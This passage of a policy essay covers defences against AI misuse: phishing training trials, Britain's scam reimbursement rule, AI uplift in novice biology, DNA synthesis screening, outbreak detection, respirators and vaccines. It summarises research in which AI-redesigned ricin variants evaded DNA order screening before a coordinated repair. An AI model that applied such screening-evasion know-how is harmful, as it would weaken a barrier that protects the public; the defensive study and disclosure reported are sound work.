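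Even a much better detector would work poorly in a call centre. Fakes are probably a tiny share of calls, so most alarms would be false, as they are with the strict classifiers that guard AI models. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The bank could still use an alarm to trigger a cheap extra check, such as ringing the customer back, and that check would provide most of the protection.

Doubts about what is real also help people who want to dismiss genuine evidence. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno describe testing it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when people had seen it on video. The experiments took place before anyone could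 make a convincing video from a one-sentence prompt, so video may not offer the same protection now.

Imperfect technical tools can add to this dividend. A politician caught on a genuine recording can point out that it has no signature, or find one detector out of five that labels it fake. A signature can help rebut the claim that a recording is fake, but only if somebody used a signing device to make it, and the most damaging recordings often come from a bystander's old phone.

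### Training people to notice

If machines can't reliably identify a deception, the usual alternative is to teach people to do it. Companies have done this with phishing for years by sending staff imitation emails and showing advice to anyone who clicks the link.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest careful trial of phishing training in healthcare. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital group in California, randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups and sent them one imitation phishing email in each of eight months during 2023. One group saw only an error page after clicking. The other four saw training pages, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

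Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Which email they received mattered far more. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

That last figure is about what simple arithmetic predicts. Suppose each email fools 10 per cent of people, independently. The chance that a given person clicks on at least one of eight is

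1 − 0.90⁸ ≈ 57%

If training lowers the click rate from 10 per cent to 8.3, the chance falls only to about 50 per cent. An attacker who needs one click from anyone in an office of 100 will succeed with a single round of emails more than 99.9 per cent of the time, with or without the training.

The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the material. Between 37 and 51 per cent of training sessions, depending on the type, ended immediately, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to click on later emails than those who didn't. Ho and colleagues think the session may have taught them something, since people who completed a static page showed no such gain. But the trial can't rule out that conscientious people are simply more likely to finish a quiz. The hospital's compulsory annual course made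 no detectable difference. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

Other large trials mostly had similar results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at one company, found that voluntary training after a click didn't help and may have done harm. In the training group, 801 people clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found a benefit, but they attribute it to the regular reminder that phishing exists, because employees rarely read the training content. They conclude that phishing is a problem of attention rather than knowledge, so making the training compulsory doesn't help.

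A more hopeful result fits that explanation. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a 2017 trial with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training worked better than teaching rules for spotting phishing. Participants were tested only ten days after the training, so the trial shows little about whether it would still help in a busy month half a year later.

Clicking is also an imperfect measure of harm. Somebody may click but refuse to enter a password, or click and quickly warn the security team, which the hospital trial did not measure. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money consider technical protection instead. A password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website works the same way however flattering or urgent the message is. But it protects only the login and doesn't stop an employee from paying a false invoice.

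### Media-literacy teaching and labels

Trials of media-literacy teaching have had somewhat better results. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of tips for spotting false news that Facebook had shown its users. Among Americans, the tips reduced the share of false headlines rated as accurate from 32 per cent to 24. Some weeks later the effect was smaller but still measurable. The tips also made people slightly more doubtful of genuine news, and this kind of doubt adds to the liar's dividend. In India, the tips helped a highly educated online sample but had no measurable effect on people in a largely rural area.

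The effects of longer teaching seem to last longer. In Bihar, one of India's poorest states, Amar and colleagues (2025) ran a four-month classroom course with about 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students who took it were better at telling true from false information, and the gain lasted at least four months after the course ended. Their parents improved too. This is the most encouraging evidence for training individuals, but the course was long and dealt mainly with health claims. No one has shown that it would help those students recognise a cloned voice.

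Labelling messages as AI-generated takes much less effort, but Hackenburg and colleagues point to research in which it did not make them less persuasive. A label could matter more in impersonation, where the deception depends entirely on who the speaker appears to be, but scammers won't label their own messages.

### Checks that work even when the victim is fooled

A company can instead assume that a fake will sometimes convince its staff, and adopt procedures that limit how much money a convinced employee can lose. One such procedure is a call-back rule, which requires staff to ring the number already on file before paying. At Arup, that call would have reached the real chief financial officer.

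Checking large payments by telephone has a modest cost. If a firm makes 200 such payments a month and each check takes ten minutes, staff spend about 33 hours a month on the telephone. At £25 an hour, that is about £10,000 a year, which is small compared with the loss from one successful fraud. Checking every £40 purchase this way would not be worthwhile, so the firm needs a threshold, and fraudsters who learn it will request payments just below it.

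A call-back also depends on having the right number. A fraudster can ask the firm to update a supplier's telephone number, then send the payment request a month later, so the firm has to check changes of contact details as well as payments. Staff also have to follow the rule when a director is angry and in a hurry, because a fraudster will imitate that. Senior managers can help a good deal by thanking staff who ring them back.

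Two-person approval adds protection only if the second person checks something the first didn't. If both have watched the same fake video call, they will make the same mistake. The second approver should confirm the instruction separately, before hearing the first one's account of it. A family can similarly agree on a code word to verify callers, although a frightened grandparent has to remember to ask for it.

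Most people paying from a phone at home have no one else to approve the payment, so their bank has to supply the check. In Britain, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Banks also delay payments that look risky. Banks need to catch fraud quickly because stolen money is hard to get back. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), payment firms recovered only 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims.

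A delay gives the bank time to phone the customer, which fraud staff call "breaking the spell". It may also let the effect of a persuasive conversation wear off, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured that fading over months, and nobody has shown how much happens in the first few hours. Some scammers prepare for the bank's call by telling victims what to say, so a delay sometimes only postpones the loss.

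### Britain's reimbursement rule

Holding payments annoys customers and costs money, so a bank that bears none of the losses has little reason to do it. Britain changed that incentive on 7 October 2024, when it began requiring payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster deceives the victim into sending money. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and firms can refuse customers who took too little care, unless those customers were vulnerable.

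Many large banks already reimbursed victims under a voluntary code. The bigger change was for firms outside the code and firms that received the money, which had generally paid nothing. Receiving firms now had a reason to look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money.

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. It compared scams between October 2024 and September 2025 with those between April and December 2023, adjusting for seasonal differences. The value of scams was about 21 per cent lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms reimbursed 65 per cent of all losses, up from 54 per cent. Their total spending on reimbursement didn't change, because the losses had fallen.

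The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. The PSR announced that the whole fall was "due to the policy", while Frontier Economics says only that the rule drove it at least partly. The main evidence for the rule's effect is that firms with the most to lose changed the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23 per cent at most. One firm said its competitors had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

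That pattern is good evidence, but it has other possible explanations. Firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards whatever the rules, and some of these firms had weak controls that they would have had to fix anyway. In the same month, a separate legal change let British banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer. The evaluation can't separate the effect of making banks pay for fraud losses from the effect of giving them more time to stop fraud.

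Critics worried that customers would become careless if banks covered their losses. There is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value for lack of care, and 0.5 per cent because the customer had invented the scam. But only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule, and it can't make people careless if they don't know about it. Some firms also said that carelessness is hard to prove. The risk may grow as more people learn about the rule.

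A more serious objection is that scammers may have shifted to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Between 2023 and 2025, losses from international scams rose from £21 million to £60 million. Losses from payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although that rise had begun before the rule. The table shows how much the assessment of the rule depends on which losses are counted.

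| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams reported within six months | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit on these figures** | **+17 to +29** |
| Further fall, if scams that take longer to report fell as much | +18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both assumptions** | **−4 to +8** |

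In purely financial terms, the rule may only have broken even. But the table leaves out the distress of victims, and Frontier Economics estimates 34,800 fewer scams a year. The figures are also based on the assumption that fraud would otherwise have stayed level. The evaluators think AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased it, which would make the rule look better, but they couldn't estimate the size of this effect.

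Firms still treat victims unevenly. They reimbursed between 21 and 94 per cent of losses, partly because they record claims differently and see different proportions of scams that the rule doesn't cover. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because the victim hadn't taken enough care, while others rejected none on those grounds. Official figures, which look better because they leave out ineligible claims, show that firms reimbursed 88 per cent of the money over the first 18 months (PSR, 2026). The cost also varies between firms, and at one of them reimbursement rose by the equivalent of 2.6 per cent of revenue.

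Banks also object that they pay for scams that begin on social media or by phone. This objection raises the question of who should bear the cost of AI misuse more generally. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

### Vigilance compared with procedure

The 21 per cent fall in scam losses and the 1.7-point fall in clicks measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that changing procedures works better than training. The evidence that vigilance is weak is also stronger than the evidence that procedural changes work well. A large randomised trial found that ordinary phishing training does little, whereas the finding that liability and stronger bank controls reduce fraud comes from a before-and-after comparison covering one year.

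Part of the argument for procedures such as call-backs and payment holds is that they don't become weaker when an attacker's messages improve. An attacker can keep trying different messages until one catches somebody tired, and a better model makes each attempt cheaper and more convincing. The procedures still depend on people, since the bank's fraud team has to act even though the customer doesn't. But that team does the work every day, with training and records, whereas a victim may face the situation only once.

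Vigilance still matters, though less than before, because someone has to find a request odd before reporting it, and one early report can protect everyone else who received the same message. Short reminders probably achieve most of what long courses do, so an employer could cut the courses and spend the time practising call-backs.

The evidence relevant to these choices has several gaps. Frontier Economics did not measure how many of the scams in its data used AI. The evaluation covers too short a period to assess investment scams, which victims may take 18 months to report. Public evidence on call-back rules and two-person approval consists mostly of cases where a firm had no such rule or ignored it, and these cases can't show how often the checks succeed.

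A large employer could fill part of the last gap by introducing a call-back rule in half its offices, chosen at random, and then having testers with cloned voices request payments from all of them. It could count how many payments staff would have released, rather than how many people believed the voice, because the rule is meant to prevent losses from fraudulent payments.

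## Combining technical and social measures against biological misuse

A call-back rule limits how much one deceived clerk can lose, but the harm from a contagious pathogen can keep growing because each infected person can infect others. Developers can limit what their models do in biology, but other people control most of the protection. Someone who gets help from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and DNA manufacturers can refuse to fill their orders. If an outbreak begins anyway, its size depends on hospitals, building managers and vaccine makers.

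### How much models help novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

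In the group with models, four people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is consistent with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

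The other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 69 per cent of people succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people finished.

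Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the common view that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. But RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the main result less reassuring, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes.

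The trial was easier than real misuse in that the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one project. But it may also understate the danger, because it tested mid-2025 models on beginners, and a trained biologist might get more out of them. It also measured how often people succeed when they try, not how many try. If a model raises each person's chance of success by a factor of 1.4 and also triples the number of people who try, successes rise by a factor of 4.2, mostly because of the extra attempts.

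Developers have added safeguards such as Fable 5's near-total block on biology without waiting for clearer evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for compulsory outside testing of models for risks including biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Both are precautionary judgements and don't show that a model has helped anyone make a weapon.

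Filters on a chat assistant also don't prevent misuse of specialised biological models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, and that fairly small models can do such work. Those viruses don't infect people, but they show why planners need a barrier that works regardless of which model produced a design.

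### The repair to DNA screening

Ordering DNA is a natural place for such a barrier, because that is when a digital design becomes physical material. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that his company and others compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

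DNA screening can miss dangerous sequences because a protein can sometimes keep its function after much of its sequence has changed. In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, worked with the protein designer David Baker to see whether AI could exploit this. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they used AI to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer and submitted the sequences to four DNA companies for screening. Almost all the sequences passed. When the team took the work to a workshop that October, a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them not to circulate the paper.

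*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the full study. Its authors include people from the companies that supply DNA and the screening software. They followed roughly the procedure that security researchers use for software flaws, working on a repair in private before publishing on 2 October 2025, nearly two years after the workshop.

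| Stage | What the screening caught |
|---|---|
| **First test, on ricin** | Almost none of the redesigned sequences |
| **Larger test, on more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins** | Some, but not consistently |
| **After the repair** | 97% of the variants judged most dangerous |

WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes the larger test. The makers of three of the four screening programs in the study updated them, but the updated programs still missed 3 per cent of the most dangerous variants, according to GlobalSpec. Nobody made any of these proteins, so it is unclear how many of the missed variants, if any, would have worked as toxins.

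This technical fix went well. A handful of specialists wrote it, and a supplier that uses an updated program benefits without retraining its staff. But the programs still rely largely on resemblance to something known. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting whether an entirely new protein would be dangerous remains a significant challenge.

A bigger gap is that the repair protects only where suppliers screen at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppliers with 80 per cent of the market screen their orders and catch 97 per cent of the dangerous ones. If buyers chose suppliers at random, the system would catch

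0.80 × 0.97 ≈ 78%

Perfect software would raise the share of dangerous orders caught to only 80 per cent, while getting every supplier to screen would raise it to 97 per cent. But dangerous buyers don't choose suppliers at random. Someone who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen may face almost no barrier, so protection depends on the weakest supplier. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer.

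### Screening rules in late 2026

Governments have moved towards making screening compulsory, but none of the three jurisdictions below requires it of every supplier.

| | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| **European Union** | Law proposed in December 2025 and still under discussion | Nobody yet under the proposed law |
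| **Britain** | Official guidance published in 2024; ministers considering a law | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |

The US policy is the most developed of the three. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs by trying to get past them, so a supplier's assurance that its screening works is no longer enough.

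The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must not run any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

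Someone who takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms that researchers made to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that the policy exempts shorter sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it encourages but doesn't require replacing benchtop machines already in use, and that some ways of altering a pathogen don't need synthetic DNA. Both still support screening.

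Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only inside the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about its reach because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the same standards. That could work for large exporters, but it gives suppliers without American customers no reason to change.

Enforcement depends on NIST, which may not have the money for it. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and the bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time. A future administration could also revise the policy. Both problems are reasons to legislate, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a January 2026 bill that would direct the Commerce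 Department to require suppliers to screen orders regardless of who the customer is. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill early in the session that begins in January 2027.

White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains that the European Commission's proposal would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and would also cover benchtop machines. According to the proposal, which the Council of the EU published, national screening rules differ or don't exist. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held only their first debate on the regulation in June 2026.

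Compulsory screening costs suppliers money and also hinders legitimate research. When RAND compared voluntary, funding-linked and compulsory screening for the EU, it also counted legitimate research that screening would delay, change or drive abroad. Planners should account for this harm, as they should when classifiers block harmless biology questions. It probably falls mainly on scientists who study the pathogens that screening is meant to detect, who are also the people most likely to develop a vaccine.

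### Detecting an outbreak early

Screening DNA orders can fail, and it cannot prevent natural pandemics. Gronvall therefore wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

A hospital test usually looks for pathogens a doctor already suspects. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal pathogens nobody thought to test for. King's College London reports that bedside metagenomics is spreading from a handful of British hospital trusts towards 30. The hope is to identify a new pathogen in the first patients it infects.

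The potential benefit is easy to calculate. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak ten days earlier means finding it when it is smaller by a factor of

2^(10/3) ≈ 10

With a tenth as many cases, contact tracers have a much better chance of reaching everyone. But officials lose the ten-day advantage if they spend those days agreeing on how to act on the result. To act quickly, a hospital needs trained staff and a direct line to the public health agency, and the agency needs an official with the authority to order isolation before the evidence is complete.

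The best evidence so far concerns ordinary patients. Charalampous and colleagues (2024) ran a metagenomic service for intensive-care patients with chest infections at a London hospital. It usually gave results in about seven hours and detected 93 per cent of the relevant pathogens that routine tests found, as well as some that doctors hadn't expected. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that 30 hospitals would catch the first cases of a new disease, since those patients might go elsewhere.

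Equipping hospitals takes years. Britain has committed more than £1 billion to a network of biosecurity centres. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports a further £65 million for biological surveillance and for medicines and vaccines against priority pathogens.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, work against any airborne pathogen. Health services can hand them out within days if they bought them beforehand. The National Audit Office found that the British government spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment between February and July 2020, and that the same items would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices.

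Those figures give a rough test for a reserve. Buying early costs £2.5 billion for certain, and buying late costs £12.5 billion if a pandemic comes. On price alone, the reserve breaks even if the chance of needing it before it expires is

2.5 ÷ 12.5 = 20%

Accounting for storage would raise that threshold somewhat. Counting the nurses who fall ill while waiting for deliveries would lower it, probably by much more. Reusable respirators, which last for years, would lower it too.

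Spending on preparedness is hard to sustain when there is no emergency. The US government handed out most of the respirators in its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and largely failed to replace them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

Trials of masks have found modest or unclear benefits. When Abaluck and colleagues (2022) promoted masks in randomly chosen villages in Bangladesh, mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. Loeb and colleagues (2022) found infection rates of 9.3 per cent among health workers given respirators and 10.5 per cent among those given ordinary medical masks, a difference too uncertain to show which is better. Both trials measured the effect of giving people masks, which many wore only part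 of the time. A well-fitted respirator worn throughout a shift probably protects better, so health services need to fit respirators and practise using them as well as store them.

Cleaner indoor air doesn't depend on anyone remembering to put something on. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps all remove or disable airborne pathogens. A standard model of infection in a shared room is

P = 1 − e^(−k/Q)

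where *P* is a person's chance of infection, *Q* is the flow of clean air, and *k* covers everything else, such as how long people stay. Suppose that an afternoon in a badly ventilated classroom gives each pupil a 20 per cent chance of infection. Tripling the clean air lowers it to about 7 per cent. The model assumes that the air mixes evenly, so it says little about two people talking face to face.

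In one of the clearest experiments, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs. Untreated air infected 35 per cent of the animals that breathed it, compared with 9.5 per cent for air from days when ultraviolet lamps were on. This is strong evidence that the lamps disable the bacteria, but much weaker evidence about their effect on a whole epidemic, because people also infect each other at home and on buses.

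A school can install portable air filters within weeks, for perhaps a few hundred dollars a room, but it then has to keep replacing the cartridges and stop teachers from switching off noisy machines. Rebuilding the ventilation takes years and usually makes sense only during a renovation. No single agency controls most indoor air, so a government has to work through building rules and the budgets of thousands of landlords.

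### Faster vaccines

Designing a vaccine can now take days, and most of the delay comes afterwards. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer in an American trial received a dose 65 days later, and Britain gave its first dose outside a trial 332 days after the genome was published. Before then, researchers had to show that a vaccine was safe and effective, and manufacturers had to make it in quantity.

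Several governments and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, want to cut the time needed to develop a vaccine to 100 days. They would prepare prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, agree on trial procedures with regulators, and pay factories to stay ready. The fund estimated that its own five-year programme, starting in 2022, would cost $3.5 billion. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days could have prevented more than 8 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. Their estimate comes from modelling a known virus, and a prototype vaccine might not suit an engineered one.

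AI may shorten some of this work. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in backing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Up to £200 million of that is credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits can speed up design and analysis, but they don't pay for trial volunteers or bottling lines, and trials and bottling took most of the 332 days.

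### How the lead times compare

| Measure | Preparation | Response once a threat appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Update to a model's classifier** | Little, if the developer already runs one | 19 days from the access order to Fable 5's return |
| **Repair to screening software** | Nearly two years from the first workshop to publication | As soon as suppliers install the update |
| **US screening policy** | 340 days to phase in, after a 15-month delay | Applies to each order |
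| **Metagenomic testing** | Years to equip hospitals | Hours for each sample |
| **Respirators** | Months to years to build a reserve cheaply | Days |
| **Cleaner air** | Weeks for portable filters, years for buildings | Already working |
| **Vaccines** | Years for prototypes and factories | 332 days for COVID-19; the target is 100 |

A model update is the quickest of these measures, while the slower ones keep working after a capability has spread. But the slower measures have lead times longer than most estimates of the adaptation buffer. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. In that time, a government could buy filters and order respirators, but it couldn't equip its hospitals for sequencing or build a vaccine factory. Nobody has measured the buffer in biology well enough to count on more time, so the slow work has to start before a test shows it is urgent.

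### When a single failure could be catastrophic

Supporters of strict controls on models object that relying on measures taken after the first infection means accepting that some attacks will succeed, when a single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill millions. They argue that nearly all the effort should go toward keeping dangerous people from getting the capability.

According to Hindustan Times, RAND says no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, so access limits need support from screening, detection and response. Whether a first infection becomes a catastrophe also depends heavily on what happens after it. The example below follows a single case to the tenth round of infections, assuming each infected person infects three others. Its percentages are invented.

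| Measures in place | People each case infects | Infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | About 59,000 |
| Respirators, cutting spread by 40% | 1.8 | About 360 |
| Respirators and cleaner air, which cuts the rest by 30% | 1.26 | About 10 |
| Both, and early isolation, which cuts the rest by another 30% | 0.88 | Fewer than one |

The last measure, isolation, turns a growing outbreak into a shrinking one. A planner who judged it by its 30 per cent alone might cut it from the budget and leave the epidemic growing.

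The reply is weaker in practice than in the table. Few places have all three measures ready, and early isolation works less well against diseases that spread before symptoms appear, as COVID-19 did. The measures also do little against a toxin such as ricin, which doesn't pass from person to person, so defense against toxins depends more on screening and police work. Until governments have built more of this protection, strict limits on what models will do in biology are worth a considerable burden on scientists. The case for building it holds however much AI helps attackers, because the next natural pandemic would require the same respirators, filters and vaccine factories.

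## Deciding who must act and who pays

Respirators and vaccine factories protect many people who never paid for them, so no single hospital or landlord has much reason to buy enough. Other defences against AI misuse have the same problem. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a hospital could spend $1 million on dividing its computer network into separate sections. This would save the hospital $600,000 in expected losses and save its patients and neighbouring clinics another $900,000. The total benefit of $1.5 million exceeds the cost, but the hospital itself would lose $400,000.

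A developer that retrains a classifier can spread the cost over millions of customers. The hospitals, water utilities, schools and small banks that have to adapt did not create the capability, and many have no spare money or staff.

### Why resilience goes unfunded

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak state capacity, a government's limited ability to carry out its decisions. Building resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to get warnings to the organisations that need them. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government has become bad at this because decades of added procedure have let too many people block decisions.

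Restricting a model is much easier, since the executive branch can do it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan add that it is "morally satisfying", because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. They also note that people on both sides of the AI debate support audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government has taken no concrete action on either.

Hospital cybersecurity fits their account. The Biden administration asked for $1.3 billion for it in the 2025 budget, and Congress didn't provide the money. A British government with a parliamentary majority faces fewer obstacles, but the NHS was still badly prepared for the WannaCry attack. Voters may be part of the reason. Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that Americans rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15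 in later damage.

Private operators have a commercial reason to neglect resilience. Steffenson observes that energy, water, transport, healthcare and finance are among the sectors most exposed to sabotage, and also have some of the strongest short-term incentives to connect everything. A water company that lets one engineer run 20 pumping stations from an office saves wages every month. The cost appears only if someone breaks in, and until then nobody can say how much protection would be worth. Warnings alone are therefore unlikely to change much, and someone has to make connection more expensive or protection cheaper.

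### Whether protection makes people careless

Even a well-funded fix could do less good than expected if people respond by taking more risks. For example, a hospital board that hears about strong safeguards on AI models might put off replacing its old servers. Economists call this moral hazard when someone else bears the losses. Road safety researchers have studied the wider pattern for decades and call it risk compensation.

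The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks. Engineering studies implied that US road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without compulsory safety features such as seat belts. In 1975, Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because drivers of safer cars took more risks. Some of his data suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, so part of the danger had moved to people the features didn't protect.

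Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied changes in American seat-belt laws and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belt wearers drove less carefully. Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR racing, where a compulsory head and neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per car rose. The clearest case of full compensation comes from Munich, where Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them.

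Hedlund (2000) offers an explanation for the differences. People compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they gain from taking more risk, and they are free to do so. A taxi driver feels better brakes at every stop and earns more by driving faster. A nurse probably doesn't know that a classifier is guarding a model somewhere else, so it gives her no reason to choose a weaker password.

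Risk compensation, in which people take less care because they feel protected, is more likely in a hospital's budget committee, which reads about programmes such as Project Glasswing and can spend the security budget on something else. If Hedlund is right, automatic updates should cause little complacency, and well-publicised rescues should cause more. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but a hospital could reduce the risk by setting dates for replacing old equipment before it hears about any new safeguard.

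Climate researchers have tested a similar worry about geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate to offset warming. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some of their about 650 German participants about a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants then spent more of their own money on cutting emissions than the others did, apparently because the plan alarmed them. Carrico and colleagues (2015) found little sign that learning about adaptation lowers support for cutting emissions, but Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found a small drop in support among people who learned about removing carbon dioxide from the air, because it made climate change seem less threatening.

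Fear of moral hazard can also lead policymakers to reject useful measures. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had groups play a game in which one player, the policymaker, could use geoengineering and the others could pay to reduce the risk of disaster. The others kept paying when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected the others to stop, so they avoided geoengineering even when it would have left everyone better off. An official who withholds a useful safeguard for fear that hospitals will relax their own precautions could make the same mistake.

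These experiments are reassuring about the public but provide much less evidence about companies, because most participants gained nothing from weaker climate policy. An oil producer or an AI developer may gain a great deal from weaker rules.

### Whether adaptation lets developers pass on costs

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". Someone else then bears the costs. A developer that expects hospitals to adapt also has less reason to delay a release or pay for a better safeguard.

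Another invented example shows why it matters who bears the loss. Suppose AI-assisted attacks on a group of hospitals would cost $100 million a year. A developer can cut that loss by 40 per cent with an $8 million safeguard. The hospitals can spend $12 million on security work that halves whatever loss remains. Each side acts only if doing so saves it money.

| Who bears the loss | Who acts | Total cost, including protection |
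|---|---|---|
| The hospitals | The hospitals | $62 million |
| The developer | The developer | $68 million |
| Each bears half | Both | $50 million |
| The developer if it omitted the safeguard, otherwise the hospitals | Both | $50 million |

When the hospitals bear the whole loss, the developer does nothing, as critics of adaptation fear. The hospitals likewise do nothing when the developer bears it all. Sharing the loss gets both to act. Britain tried this by splitting scam losses between the sending and receiving firms. The rule in the last row works equally well in theory, but to apply it, a court or regulator has to know which safeguard the developer should have used.

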